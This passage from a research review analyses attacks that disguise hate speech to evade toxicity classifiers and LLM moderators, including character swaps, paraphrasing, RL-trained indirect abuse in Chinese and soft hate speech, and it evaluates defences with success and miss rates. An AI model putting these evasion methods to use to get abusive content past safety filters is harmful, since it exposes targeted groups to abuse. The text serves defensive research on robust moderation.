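| PWWS | 93.3 | 84.2 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 88.3 | 84.7 |
| TextFooler | 96.6 | 88.3 | 97.4 | 99.1 | 91.7 | 97.5 | 99.1 |
| TextFooler, group names left alone | 85.7 | 76.7 | 95.5 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 92.8 |
| Paraphrase | 84.9 | 79.8 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 88.3 | 79.8 |

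DeepWordBug, which changes only characters, was usually the least successful attack, but it got at least two thirds of the texts past every detector. On a third sample of 120 texts, drawn from a set of language models that included some newer ones, it succeeded against omni-Moderation 76.1% of the time. Raters judged most of the successful versions they checked to be as hateful as the originals.

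Against Perspective, TextFooler needed an average of 322 submissions per text and paraphrasing needed 18. At the free limit of one request per second, 322 submissions took a little over five minutes. Attackers can also train a copy of a detector and test their changes on the copy, but fewer of the resulting texts then get past the real detector.

OpenAI's newer model did slightly better than the old one. On the same texts, five of the six attacks succeeded less often against it, and the average success rate was 4 percentage points lower. Some of this difference may come from the threshold. Both studies counted a text as evading OpenAI's model if it scored below 0.37, but two models can give very different scores to equally hateful texts. The original study used a threshold of 0.055 for the older model, text-Moderation, when choosing its texts, which suggests that this model often gave hateful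 text low scores. It would therefore be easier to evade at 0.37 than at a threshold suited to its scores. A fairer comparison would set each model's threshold so that both had the same rate of false alarms.

### What the mismatched thresholds did to the results

The two thresholds caused another problem in the original study. When the researchers chose their sample, they counted a text as hateful if text-Moderation scored it above 0.055, but in the attack they counted it as evading the detector if it scored below 0.37. Six of the 120 texts scored between these thresholds, so they counted as evading the detector before anyone had changed a letter. Becker and colleagues think this probably biased the original success rates upwards, and the rates on their new sample were mostly lower.

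The possible size of the direct effect is easy to calculate. If an attack succeeds on a share $a$ of the other 114 texts, and the six count as successes too, the reported rate is

$$\frac{6+114a}{120}=a+0.05\,(1-a)$$

An attack with a true success rate of 70% would appear to succeed 71.5% of the time, and the error shrinks as $a$ rises. The published rates may not contain this error, because the attack software seems to have left out the texts that already passed. DeepWordBug's published rate of 0.728 equals 83/114, and no whole number of texts out of 120 gives that figure. The other rates for text-Moderation, except TextBugger's, don't fit 120 texts either.

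The pattern of the decline also suggests other causes. Between the original and the new sample, success rates fell by an average of 8 percentage points for Perspective, 5 for TweetHate and 2 for OpenAI's omni-Moderation. If the mismatch were the main cause, the rate for omni-Moderation should have fallen most, since the other two detectors had the same threshold throughout. The six texts may have been borderline for all three detectors, which would make the whole sample a little easier to attack, but six texts out of 120 can change a rate by at most 5 points.

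Chance could account for much of the rest of the fall. At a success rate of about 85%, the difference between two random samples of 120 has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. Becker and colleagues report that the fall is statistically significant ($p=0.0012$), but their test treats 12 success rates as independent even though all the attacks on a given detector use the same texts. The mismatch is a flaw in the original study, but correcting it does not change the conclusion that simple character changes defeat OpenAI's newer model most of the time.

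### Misspelled abuse and large language models

A prompted large language model can match these specialised detectors on unaltered text. Becker and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the United Nations' definition of hate speech and asked it to label the original *HateBench* texts. It reached an F1 of 0.865, compared with 0.844 for TweetHate, the best detector in their replication. The experiments on typos and split words described earlier give some reason to expect that such models can also read misspelled insults, but deciding whether a comment breaks a rule takes more than recognising its words.

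Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harder to Defend*, tested both parts in Chinese. They trained a language model to write toxic replies to discussion topics, then used reinforcement learning to make its replies more indirect. The training rewarded a reply if GPT-4o-mini labelled it safe and a separate judgement found it harmful, indirect and natural. Finally, smaller models respelled parts of the indirect replies by substituting characters that sound alike, swapping neighbouring characters, mixing in traditional characters, or replacing words with emoji.

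When Kang and colleagues rewarded the model only for evading the detector, it learned to write harmless or irrelevant text, and human annotators found just 9.6% of its replies toxic. When they also rewarded quality, 77.5% were toxic. Only toxic replies counted in the results.

They tested these replies on seven detectors that were not used in the training, so this was a transfer attack. The table shows the percentage of toxic texts that each detector labelled safe. The first column averages the results across five public collections of Chinese posts.

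| Detector | Public collections | Direct replies | Indirect replies | Indirect and respelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent moderation service | 80.5 | 84.1 | 90.3 | 91.8 |
| Baidu moderation service | 82.7 | 83.7 | 90.1 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.6 | 70.9 | 79.2 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.8 | 55.9 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.8 | 55.2 | 64.9 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.6 | 32.6 | 44.8 | 46.7 |
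| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.4 | 34.2 | 41.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | 54.4 | 59.5 | 68.4 | 69.5 |

Kang and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but they are miss rates, because the texts were not limited to ones a detector had flagged before the attack. The detectors missed more than half of the public posts without any attack, so the 69.5% in the last row mostly reflects toxic text they would have missed anyway.

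Indirect wording raised the average miss rate by 8.9 percentage points, while respelling raised it by only 1.1. Respelling slightly lowered the miss rates of Gemini and DeepSeek-R1. The effect also varied among the four kinds of respelling. Substituting characters that sound alike raised Claude's miss rate from 64.9% to 71.2% and Qwen3-8B's from 44.8% to 53.0%, whereas emoji made the replies easier for Qwen3-8B and Gemini to detect.

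These results do not show that large language models handle misspelled insults well. Kang and colleagues respelled the replies only after making them indirect, and by then few contained an open insult to disguise. One typical reply mocks a man for "showing everyone what ineffective speech looks like". Replacing a character in "speech" hides very little, because that word is not what makes the reply hostile. Respelling the direct replies would have been a better test.

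CNTP, one of the public collections, was built to study disguised toxic text. The five language models missed an average of 43% of its toxic posts, compared with 44% in the other four collections. This is only weak evidence about the effect of disguise, because the posts differ in many other ways and CNTP contains original as well as respelled text.

Neither these experiments nor the *HateBench* replication shows how often a prompted language model flags an English insult but misses it when it is respelled. Measuring this would require giving the model a set of toxic and harmless comments, before and after altering them, and comparing its answers under one fixed policy prompt. The prompt has to stay the same because it is part of the classifier. Hartmann and colleagues point out that users of prompted safety models rarely track changes to their prompts, so two studies of the same model may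 test different definitions of toxicity.

### Why the language models missed indirect abuse

The type of hostility affected miss rates more than the spelling did. Kang and colleagues sorted the original posts by their main intent. GPT-5.4 missed 51% of the indirect replies derived from direct attacks and 83% of those derived from sarcastic posts. The corresponding figures were 49% and 81% for Claude, and 65% and 91% for Gemini. Respelling the replies derived from direct attacks raised the miss rate by at most 2.4 percentage points.

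Missing context explains some of these errors. The detectors received only the reply, while the people who rated its harmfulness also saw the topic it answered. A sarcastic reply that is cruel in conversation can be meaningless on its own. Dinan and colleagues' BERT classifier had the same problem. Giving a language model the whole conversation is simple, and without a test that does so, it is unclear how many of the misses would remain. Some of the replies are also mild enough that many moderators would leave them up.

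Larger models did not consistently perform better. Of the four sizes of Qwen3 that Kang and colleagues compared, the 14-billion-parameter model missed the most respelled replies, at 65%. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, missed 51%, more than the 8-billion model in the table. Tsuji and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models did better on typos. A model may interpret a sentence correctly and still not classify it as abuse.

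The table also can't show which detector is best, because it covers no harmless text. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B missed the least, and Kang and colleagues describe them as more robust, but they may flag more text of every kind. Tencent's and Baidu's services may flag less, since a commercial service that handles huge volumes of ordinary messages has good reason to avoid false alarms.

### Hostile arguments in polite language

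*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) examines soft hate speech, a form of hostility that needs neither insults nor sarcasm. A writer states a value that most readers share, such as community safety, and makes a factual-sounding claim that some group threatens it. The writer never says that the group should be expelled, leaving readers to draw that conclusion themselves. Su and colleagues distinguish this from hard hate speech, which includes slurs, threats and thinly disguised abuse.

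They built their benchmark by working backwards from openly hateful posts. A language model extracted each post's target and conclusion. A program then looked for a premise that would support the conclusion and split the premise into a shared value and a claim about the group. Only these last two parts went into the final text. At each step, the program scored the candidates by

$$r=\log\frac{\text{effect}+\varepsilon}{\text{cost}+\varepsilon}$$

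The effect is high if a separate model rates one statement as supporting the next and not contradicting it. The cost is an estimate of how hard the step is to follow, based partly on how unlikely the wording is according to several language models. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the ratio stable. The program kept the highest-scoring chains, resulting in 4,745 texts about 28 target groups.

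Su and colleagues tested fine-tuned classifiers, general language models and specialised safety models. All three groups detected soft hate speech less well than hard hate speech. Detection improved substantially when the researchers added the unstated steps of the argument to the text. This suggests that the models can recognise the hostile position once the reasoning is explicit, and that their main difficulty is inferring a conclusion the writer left out.

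Some of this decline was inevitable because of how the benchmark was built. The program that generated the texts kept only those that passed an external safety filter, so detectors similar to that filter would be expected to miss many of them. The comparison still shows that the problem affects several kinds of model, but the size of the decline may be different for posts written by people on a platform.

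A rule that forbids an insult also forbids its misspellings, so a classifier that passes "idi0t" has made an error. But Su and colleagues describe their soft hate speech texts as superficially compliant with platform policies, so a model that passes them may be applying its instructions correctly. An operator who wants a language model to catch such arguments needs a policy that forbids them and distinguishes them from ordinary disputes about crime or immigration.

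## Experiments with defences

Some of the attacks described so far have an obvious remedy. If writers replace letters with digits, a program can change them back before the comment reaches the classifier. Developers can also train the classifier on altered comments, change how it represents words, or prove that certain substitutions can't change its output. All of these defences have raised scores in some experiment, but the gain depends heavily on the test, and most of them reduce performance on ordinary text.

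### Attacking the defended system

Suppose a platform puts a cleaning step $g$ in front of its classifier $f$. An attack on the classifier alone looks for a version $x'$ of the comment with $f(x')\le t$, where $t$ is the threshold. If researchers then pass those same versions through the cleaning step, they learn only whether it repairs text that was meant to fool a different system. An adaptive retest searches for a version that satisfies

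$$f(g(x'))\le t$$

A writer who finds that digits no longer work can drop a letter instead, and only the second search would discover this.

A convincing retest also includes text changes that the defence was not designed to handle, and allows the attack enough queries to the classifier that more would not help. It must also measure false positives on both misspelled and ordinary harmless comments, because otherwise a classifier that flags every unusual spelling as abuse would look excellent.

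Of the toxicity experiments in this section, those with ToxicTrap come closest to testing a defence against attacks that take it into account. Bespalov and colleagues ran new attacks on their retrained classifiers, although only with greedy search. Most of the other experiments, including those that switched off attention heads, used alterations that took no account of the defence.

### Cleaning the input

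Look-alike characters are the easiest to undo, since a table can map each one to the letter it imitates. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, tests a clean-up step of this kind on 520 prompts. Six kinds of obfuscation lowered the classifier's macro-averaged F1 from 0.496 to 0.405 on average, and the clean-up raised it to about 0.474. The share of predictions that differed from those on the unaltered prompts fell from 8.7% to 3.0%, and to zero for look-alikes. The developers wrote both the alterations and the clean-up, and they don't present the result as evidence about an adaptive attacker.

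For character models, Gröndahl and colleagues tried removing all spaces from both the training and the test comments, so that an attacker can't change a comment's score by adding or removing spaces. The F1 for hateful comments fell from 0.75 to 0.74 for logistic regression and from 0.75 to 0.72 for the small neural network. The defence doesn't protect against respelled or added words, and word-based models can't use it because they need spaces to separate words.

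Spelling correction is less dependable. Gröndahl and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf spell-checker on comments with swapped letters. The LSTM's F1 rose from 0.40 to 0.67, close to its original 0.70. The F1 of the convolutional and recurrent network trained on the smallest collection of tweets rose only from 0.23 to 0.43, against an original 0.69. That network had learned to treat unknown words as signs of a harmless comment, so any misspelling corrected to a word outside its small vocabulary would still have made the comment more likely to be classified as harmless.

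A spell-checker replaces a word that is not in its dictionary with a similar one that is. If a respelled swear word happens to be a real word, like "duck", the checker leaves it unchanged. It can also pick the wrong replacement, as in *SWE2* (Mou, Ye and Lee, 2020), where the checker turned a misspelling of "bring" into "brain". And it can overwrite correct words, because most dictionaries lack surnames, slang and newly coined insults. This last error is a particular problem for moderation, since a new slur may become an innocent word before the classifier receives it. Cleaning also did little against the human respellings that Le and colleagues collected from real comments.

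Khan, Shahid and Singh (2022), in *White-Box Attacks on Hate-speech BERT Classifiers in German*, built a corrector that learns which spellings resemble each other. It compares each word with every word in the training data and substitutes the closest match if the two are similar enough. The corrector reduced the share of texts on which a white-box typo attack succeeded from 73.1% to 9.5% in one German collection (HASOC) and from 93.5% to 5.3% in another (GermEval). But HASOC has only 3,054 training texts, and many words in its test set don't occur in them, so the corrector damaged the text by replacing unfamiliar words with familiar ones.

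The other defence from Khan and colleagues adds a third label, "abstain", and trains BERT to use it for text with typos. Attack success fell to 1% on HASOC and 11.1% on GermEval. They acknowledge that when the model abstains, the platform doesn't learn whether the comment is hateful, although a moderator could look at it. They don't report accuracy on unaltered comments for either defence, so a model that abstained at every accidental typo could have scored just as well. They also don't say whether they searched for new typos against the defended models or reused the old ones.

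Some cleaning methods specifically target negated insults. Alexiou and Mertoguno describe an earlier proposal to delete the negated part of a sentence. Both that method and their own correction could hide real insults such as "you are not just an idiot". Another team added sentiment analysis to toxicity detection and got similar results with and without it.

### Training on altered comments

In adversarial training, developers add altered copies of comments to the training data and keep the original labels. The classifier then learns to minimise its error on both versions,

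$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x),y)+L(f(x'),y)\right]$$

where $L$ measures the error, $y$ is the correct label and $x'$ is the altered copy of $x$. Retraining on messages that crowdworkers wrote to fool a model follows the same idea, with people in place of a program.

Gröndahl and colleagues doubled the training data by adding copies with the same kind of alteration as in the test. Each cell shows the F1 for hateful comments under attack, before and after this training.

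| Alteration | Logistic regression, characters | Logistic regression, words | LSTM | CNN+GRU, racist and sexist tweets | CNN+GRU, tweets on refugees and Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Typos | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.30 → 0.42 | 0.40 → 0.66 | 0.27 → 0.67 | 0.23 → 0.61 |
| Digits | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.04 → 0.48 | 0.19 → 0.71 | 0.09 → 0.77 | 0.03 → 0.76 |
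| Spaces added | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.18 → 0.44 | 0.42 → 0.64 | 0.43 → 0.66 | 0.08 → 0.63 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Common words added | 0.48 → 0.68 | 0.48 → 0.44 | 0.27 → 0.68 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.18 → 0.70 |

Most scores returned close to their original levels. Digit substitution was the easiest attack to defend against because the rule always makes the same replacements, so the classifier can learn "idi0t" as another word. Removing the spaces still defeated every word-based model, because each joined comment is a new word and training on other joined comments doesn't help the model recognise it. The character model recovered completely, since most of the letter sequences it uses remain when the spaces are removed.

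The training sometimes made a model worse. Extra spaces had not hurt the character model before training, but its score on comments containing them fell from 0.75 to 0.71 afterwards. Gröndahl and colleagues give no scores on unaltered comments for the retrained models, so the full extent of the harm is unknown. They also don't report whether training on one alteration, such as digits, helps against another, such as typos.

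Kurita and colleagues did measure the cost, at least for BERT. They trained their four classifiers on comments with the same kinds of respelling and repeated harmless text as the test comments. Recall under attack, in percent, changed as follows:

| Classifier | Jigsaw 2018, ordinary training | Jigsaw 2018, adversarial training | OffensEval, ordinary training | OffensEval, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
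| Logistic regression | 34.4 | 63.2 | 24.6 | 40.8 |
| fastText | 48.5 | 64.3 | 35.0 | 54.0 |
| ELMo | 56.9 | 69.6 | 35.0 | 57.9 |
| BERT | 60.4 | 76.5 | 34.2 | 44.6 |

On the Wikipedia comments, the word-counting model, logistic regression, gained most, and BERT's lead over it halved from 26 points to 13. The reported F1 and recall imply that both models now had a precision of about 51% on the altered text, so the remaining gap is not due to a more lenient threshold. Logistic regression probably benefited from the alterations being predictable. For example, the scrambling rule can produce only five misspellings of "idiot", and a model trained on all five can give each its own weight, but it would still have no weight for any other misspelling.

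On the tweets, BERT appears to do worse than the recurrent networks mostly because of the classification thresholds. BERT's precision under attack was about 73%, compared with 52% for the two recurrent networks, and all three models had almost the same AUC.

The main drawback was an increase in false alarms. On unaltered Wikipedia comments, BERT's recall hardly changed, but its false alarms rose from about 75 to about 86 for every 100 toxic comments. On the unaltered tweets, they rose from about 61 to about 100 of the 620 harmless ones. A platform would have these extra false alarms every day, even when nobody was trying to evade the filter.

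### Attacking retrained classifiers again

Bespalov and colleagues trained their transformers on ToxicTrap's output and then ran ToxicTrap against the retrained models. For the tweet classifier, they also tried training on the output of five other attacks: DeepWordBug, TextBugger, PWWS, TextFooler and A2T. The last two columns give recall and F1 on unaltered text, averaged over the classes or labels.

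| Classifier and training | Attack success (%) | Words changed (%) | Submissions per comment | Recall, unaltered | F1, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, tweets, ordinary | 72.2 | 19.4 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| BERT, tweets, ToxicTrap | 11.2 | 33.1 | 75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| BERT, tweets, five other attacks | 6.1 | 33.2 | 78 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| DistilBERT, binary, ordinary | 99.3 | 6.8 | 48 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
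| DistilBERT, binary, ToxicTrap | 60.3 | 13.0 | 104 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| DistilBERT, multilabel, ordinary | 98.8 | 7.0 | 49 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| DistilBERT, multilabel, ToxicTrap | 71.7 | 11.8 | 91 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The improvement on tweets is large, and training on ToxicTrap alone did not measurably reduce performance on ordinary text. The attack had succeeded almost every time on the Jigsaw comments, and it still succeeded on most of them after retraining, but it needed about twice as many submissions and had to change nearly twice as many words.

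Training on the five other attacks was meant to test whether the protection extends to an attack the model has not seen. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that it did because different attacks share patterns. In this experiment, the overlap was nearly complete. TextBugger uses the same four kinds of character change as ToxicTrap, and their version of A2T can draw synonyms from the same 20 nearest neighbours in the same set of word vectors. The model had therefore already seen ToxicTrap's individual changes, though not in that combination. A test with human respellings or added text would better measure protection against unfamiliar attacks.

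The low rates on tweets might also rise under beam search, which had worked much better than greedy search before retraining. Bespalov and colleagues did not try it on the retrained model. ToxicTrap also alters only toxic comments, so every successful alteration in the training data has a toxic label. A classifier could therefore learn to treat strange wording as a sign of abuse. It would then resist the attack but also flag harmless comments that are badly typed, and testing it on clean comments would not expose the problem.

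Mou and Lee (2024), in *An Effective, Robust and Fairness-aware Hate Speech Detection Framework*, found much smaller benefits. They trained a recurrent network on top of BERT's vectors, with and without added examples that were altered or machine-written, and attacked it with the methods that had produced those examples. Adding all of these examples improved its score by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, though the network was already fairly robust.

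In their results, logistic regression, an older method, also had precision 3 to 6 points higher than a standard BERT classifier under every attack. This is poor evidence that it would miss fewer altered comments. It already flagged fewer comments than BERT on ordinary text, with higher precision (91% against 88%) and lower recall (79% against 87%), and its lead under attack may only reflect that difference.

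### Changing how the classifier represents words

Adversarial training doesn't change BERT's tokenizer, which still splits a respelled insult into unfamiliar fragments. Kurita and colleagues tried to repair the representation itself with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct clean input from damaged input. They altered 70% of the words in text from the web and from Jigsaw 2019, then trained a small transformer to predict the original words from the characters and the surrounding text. A recurrent classifier used this transformer's internal vectors together with fastText's. With this method, developers have to anticipate the kinds of respelling, but not which words people will respell.

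The result was better than BERT against respelling and worse against added text. On Jigsaw 2018, respelling alone left the denoising model with a recall of 64%, compared with BERT's 61%. Repeated harmless text left it with 81%, compared with 88%. Because the two models had different weaknesses, Kurita and colleagues averaged their scores. These are the results for Jigsaw 2018 under the combined attack, in percent, with precision calculated from the reported F1 and recall:

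| Classifier | Recall, ordinary training | Precision | Recall, adversarial training | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.4 | 59 | 76.5 | 51 |
| Denoising model | 59.7 | 60 | 73.3 | 51 |
| Average of the two | 72.5 | 50 | 79.9 | 52 |

With ordinary training, averaging seems to add 12 points of recall, but it also lowers precision by about 9, and the combined F1 is slightly below that of either model alone. Much of the recall gain therefore comes from flagging more comments of every kind, which a lower threshold would also have done. After adversarial training, averaging adds only 3 points of recall over BERT, but with no loss of precision. The benefit is clearer on the tweets, where the combination matched the denoising model's recall of about 60% and raised precision from about 51% to 62%.

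SWE2, a system by Mou and colleagues, focuses on the word with the strongest sentiment or, if there is none, a word that resembles an entry in a list of hate terms. It represents this word by its letters and pronunciation, and two recurrent networks process the text on either side using BERT or fastText vectors. The attack changed one word in every test message by swapping, deleting or replacing a character, and the training data contained no such changes. SWE2's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.1%, while that of the best of seven other classifiers, a convolutional and recurrent network, fell from 95.7% to 84.1%.

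The letters and sounds do not seem to explain the model's robustness. When Mou and colleagues removed both, accuracy was 95.7% without alterations and 95.6% when half the messages contained one. This was probably because the reduced model no longer used the chosen word, which is usually the one that the attack alters, and could classify most messages from the rest of the text.

Separating hateful from harmless messages was easier in this dataset than it would be on a platform. Of the 83,515 harmless messages, 72,457 are random tweets from which Mou and colleagues had removed everything with a hate term or negative sentiment, so a classifier could do well by telling cheerful tweets from angry ones. SWE2 detected 99% of hateful messages that contained one listed hate term, but only 69% of those with none. An adaptive attacker might also exploit the way SWE2 chooses a word, by adding a more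 emotional word elsewhere in the message so that the system selects it instead of the insult. Mou and colleagues did not test this.

### Guarantees against listed substitutions

The defences above can fail against a search that nobody has tried yet. Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof. *SAFER* (2020) starts from a table that gives each word $x_i$ a set of permitted replacements $S_{x_i}$, including the word itself. For a comment $X$, the versions an attacker may use are

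$$S_X=\{X' : \|X'-X\|_0\le R,\ x'_i\in S_{x_i}\ \text{for all } i\}$$

where $\|X'-X\|_0$ is the number of words that differ and $R$ is the most that may. The classifier is certifiably robust on $X$ if it gives the correct label to every version in $S_X$. Checking them one by one is rarely possible. A 20-word comment with five options for each word, and no limit on how many may change, has $5^{20}$ versions, or about 95 trillion.

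Interval bound propagation encloses the vectors of all permitted replacements for a word in a region, passes these regions through the network, and calculates the worst score that could result. SAFER instead averages the classifier's answers over random substitutions. If the correct label leads by a large enough margin, no permitted combination of substitutions can change the result.

Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, applied interval bounds and SAFER to Jigsaw 2019. For a convolutional network, interval bounds raised the share of comments with a certified correct label from 27.0% to 93.4%, while AUC on ordinary text fell from 0.957 to 0.913. For BERT, SAFER raised the share from 95.0% to 96.7% and left AUC almost unchanged. In the convolutional network's original result, the method couldn't rule out a successful attack on the remaining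 73% of comments, but such an attack wouldn't necessarily succeed.

These percentages are a poor measure of robustness on toxic comments, which make up only about 8% of Jigsaw 2019. A program that called every comment harmless would be right about 92% of the time, and no substitution could change its answer, so its certified accuracy would also be about 92%. The convolutional network may have shifted somewhat towards calling everything harmless. Differences in its false-alarm rate between comments about different groups almost vanished, which is what would happen if it rarely flagged anything. A platform would need the certified accuracy for toxic comments alone, which Pruksachatkun and colleagues don't give.

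The guarantee also covers only the substitutions in the table, not typos, look-alike characters, missing spaces, added sentences or unlisted synonyms. Extending the table creates a different problem, because the proof assumes that no replacement changes the correct label. For BERT, Pruksachatkun and colleagues used the 100 nearest words to each token. If an insult's neighbours include a milder word, as when ToxicTrap replaced a vulgar adjective with "lousy", a classifier that meets the guarantee must wrongly give the mild version the same label as the insult.

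### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Most defences address one kind of alteration, such as typos or synonyms, so an attacker can switch to another. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, try to avoid this by relying on two features that all these attacks share. The altered comment keeps its meaning, and the detector would have caught the original. Their method uses a language model to rewrite each incoming comment several times, scores every version with several detectors, and classifies the comment by the weighted average of the scores. Suppose an altered insult scores 0.2, but four rewrites of it score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With equal weights, the average is 0.64, so the comment is now flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

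Chai and colleagues also alternate between retraining the detectors and the weighting on attacked text. They tested the system on hate speech, rumours and extremist content, against known and new attacks, and report better accuracy under attack. Their argument depends on the rewrites being as abusive as the original, which may not hold, since some of the paraphrases in the *HateBench* replication had lost their hatefulness. If the rewriting model softens insults, averaging would lower the score of undisguised abuse as well. A busy platform would also need a lot of computing power, because it would have to generate and score several texts for every comment.

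Other recent work tries to supply more realistic training data. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) derives its rules from real Korean examples, including changes based on sound, letter shape and transliteration. The paper uses the resulting dataset, KOTOX, to fine-tune detectors on obfuscated text and to train models that restore or soften it. These rules should match what people write better than random typos do, but they will need updating as habits change.

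The defence in *ReCAST* (2026) has been tested only on risky text messages, not on toxic comments. A large language model marks the obfuscated parts of each message, names the type of obfuscation and restores the original wording. A smaller model learns to do the same before it learns to classify. It then needs no separate correction step when in use, which might avoid some of the errors a spell-checker makes.

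Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense*, need no altered text at all. Their method, PuRe, takes the matrix $X$ of a text's token vectors, finds the direction $v_1$ that accounts for most of its variation, and removes it:

$$X\leftarrow X-(Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

The model is then fine-tuned as usual. The idea is that attacks exploit a few dominant directions, so spreading the vectors more evenly leaves fewer weak points. On tasks such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, Wang and colleagues report greater robustness with about the same accuracy on unaltered text. Results could differ for toxic comments, since a single insult often decides the label and the direction that PuRe removes might carry part of that signal.

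## What moderation practice shows about relying on automated filters

The experiments measure recall on comments that somebody has altered, but a platform receives a mixture. If writers disguise a fraction $a$ of the toxic comments, the classifier's overall recall is

$$R=(1-a)\,R_{\text{clean}}+a\,R_{\text{altered}}$$

The fixed alterations of Wikipedia comments by Kurita and colleagues supply both values: 0.914 and 0.597 for BERT, and 0.822 and 0.344 for logistic regression on words. Out of 1,000 toxic comments, the two classifiers would miss these numbers:

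| Share of toxic comments altered | Missed by BERT | Missed by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86 | 178 |
| 10% | 118 | 226 |
| 50% | 245 | 417 |

When $a$ is 10%, about 77 of BERT's 118 misses are undisguised comments. Disguised comments make up half of its misses only when $a$ reaches about 18%. A platform with few evaders therefore misses more abuse because of ordinary errors than because of evasion.

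Nobody appears to have published a measured value of $a$. The usual datasets can't supply one because, as Kurita and colleagues point out, the people who wrote the comments faced no toxicity filter and had no reason to disguise their words. The share probably also depends on the filter, since a stricter one gives more people a reason to respell words.

A platform could estimate $a$ by having people label a random sample of comments before the filter acts. Outsiders mostly see what the filter missed, and disguised comments are overrepresented there. Their share among the missed comments is

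$$b=\frac{a\,(1-R_{\text{altered}})}{1-R}$$

If 10% of abusive comments are written to evade the filter and the filter is BERT, such comments make up 34% of the abuse it misses. A researcher who sampled only the missed abuse would therefore think evasion was more than three times as common as it is.

### The cost of a stricter filter

The simplest way to catch more disguised abuse is to lower the threshold. Going from 0.8 to 0.5 would have caught five more of the nine hand-altered insults that Gröndahl and colleagues submitted to Perspective API in 2018. But they also added a common swear word to five harmless sentences:

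| Sentence before the swear word was added | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| You are great | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| I love you | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| I am so tired | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Oh damn! | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Food is amazing | 0.02 | 0.68 |

A threshold of 0.8 flags three of the five sentences with swear words, while 0.5 flags all five, plus the original "Oh damn!". The researchers picked these sentences by hand, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't measure how steep it is.

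The effect of the threshold on F1 depends on the classifier. Becker and colleagues plotted F1 against the threshold for nine detectors in their *HateBench* replication. For TweetHate and three others, F1 changed little across a wide range of thresholds. Perspective and OpenAI's omni-Moderation gave many texts middling scores, and their F1 fell quickly on both sides of the best threshold.

A threshold that works well on average can still fail badly for one group. At the threshold Becker and colleagues chose for the best overall F1, Perspective flagged 595 texts as hate speech against gay people, 87 correctly and 508 wrongly, a precision of 15%. One wrongly flagged text said that gay people are awesome and that its writer was glad to be gay. The problem disappeared when they reran the test on the original study's results, so they attribute it to their thresholds. The data may also have contributed.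 The replication generated only 486 texts per group, so the 595 flagged texts presumably include human-written comments.

Matching more spellings also flags harmless words. A word list that accepts any string one character away from "idiot" catches "idi0t" but also flags "idiom". Exact matches can be false positives too, because a person who reports being called a slur uses the same word as the attacker. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) describes how Twitter gave the analytics firm Sprinklr its internal list of more than 300 slurs. Sprinklr searched two months of posts for them and found many false positives.

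Some of these errors affect speakers of particular languages and dialects. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a two-part article for the civil-liberties group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), York and McSherry (2026) cite leaked Meta documents reporting that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. They also cite a 2025 report that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies hired few annotators who spoke them. Neither finding directly concerns toxicity scores, but a filter that learns to treat unusual spellings as disguised abuse clearly risks flagging harmless comments in a dialect without a settled spelling.

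### What platforms report under EU law

The most detailed public figures come from the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires platforms to explain their decisions to restrict content, submit those explanations to a public database, and let users appeal. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also publish accuracy figures for their automated systems.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines eight platforms' transparency reports for the second half of 2025, the first period reported on a common template. The figures in these reports cover every kind of violation, including spam and nudity, so they don't give recall on toxic comments, let alone disguised ones.

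They also can't be compared with one another, as a short calculation shows. Let $A$ be accuracy, $P$ precision, $R$ recall and $v$ the share of violating items in the test sample. The errors consist of missed violations, $v(1-R)$, and false alarms, $vR(1-P)/P$. Together they must equal $1-A$, so

$$v=\frac{1-A}{1-2R+R/P}$$

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
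|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | at most 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | at most 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 63–86% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | over 100% |

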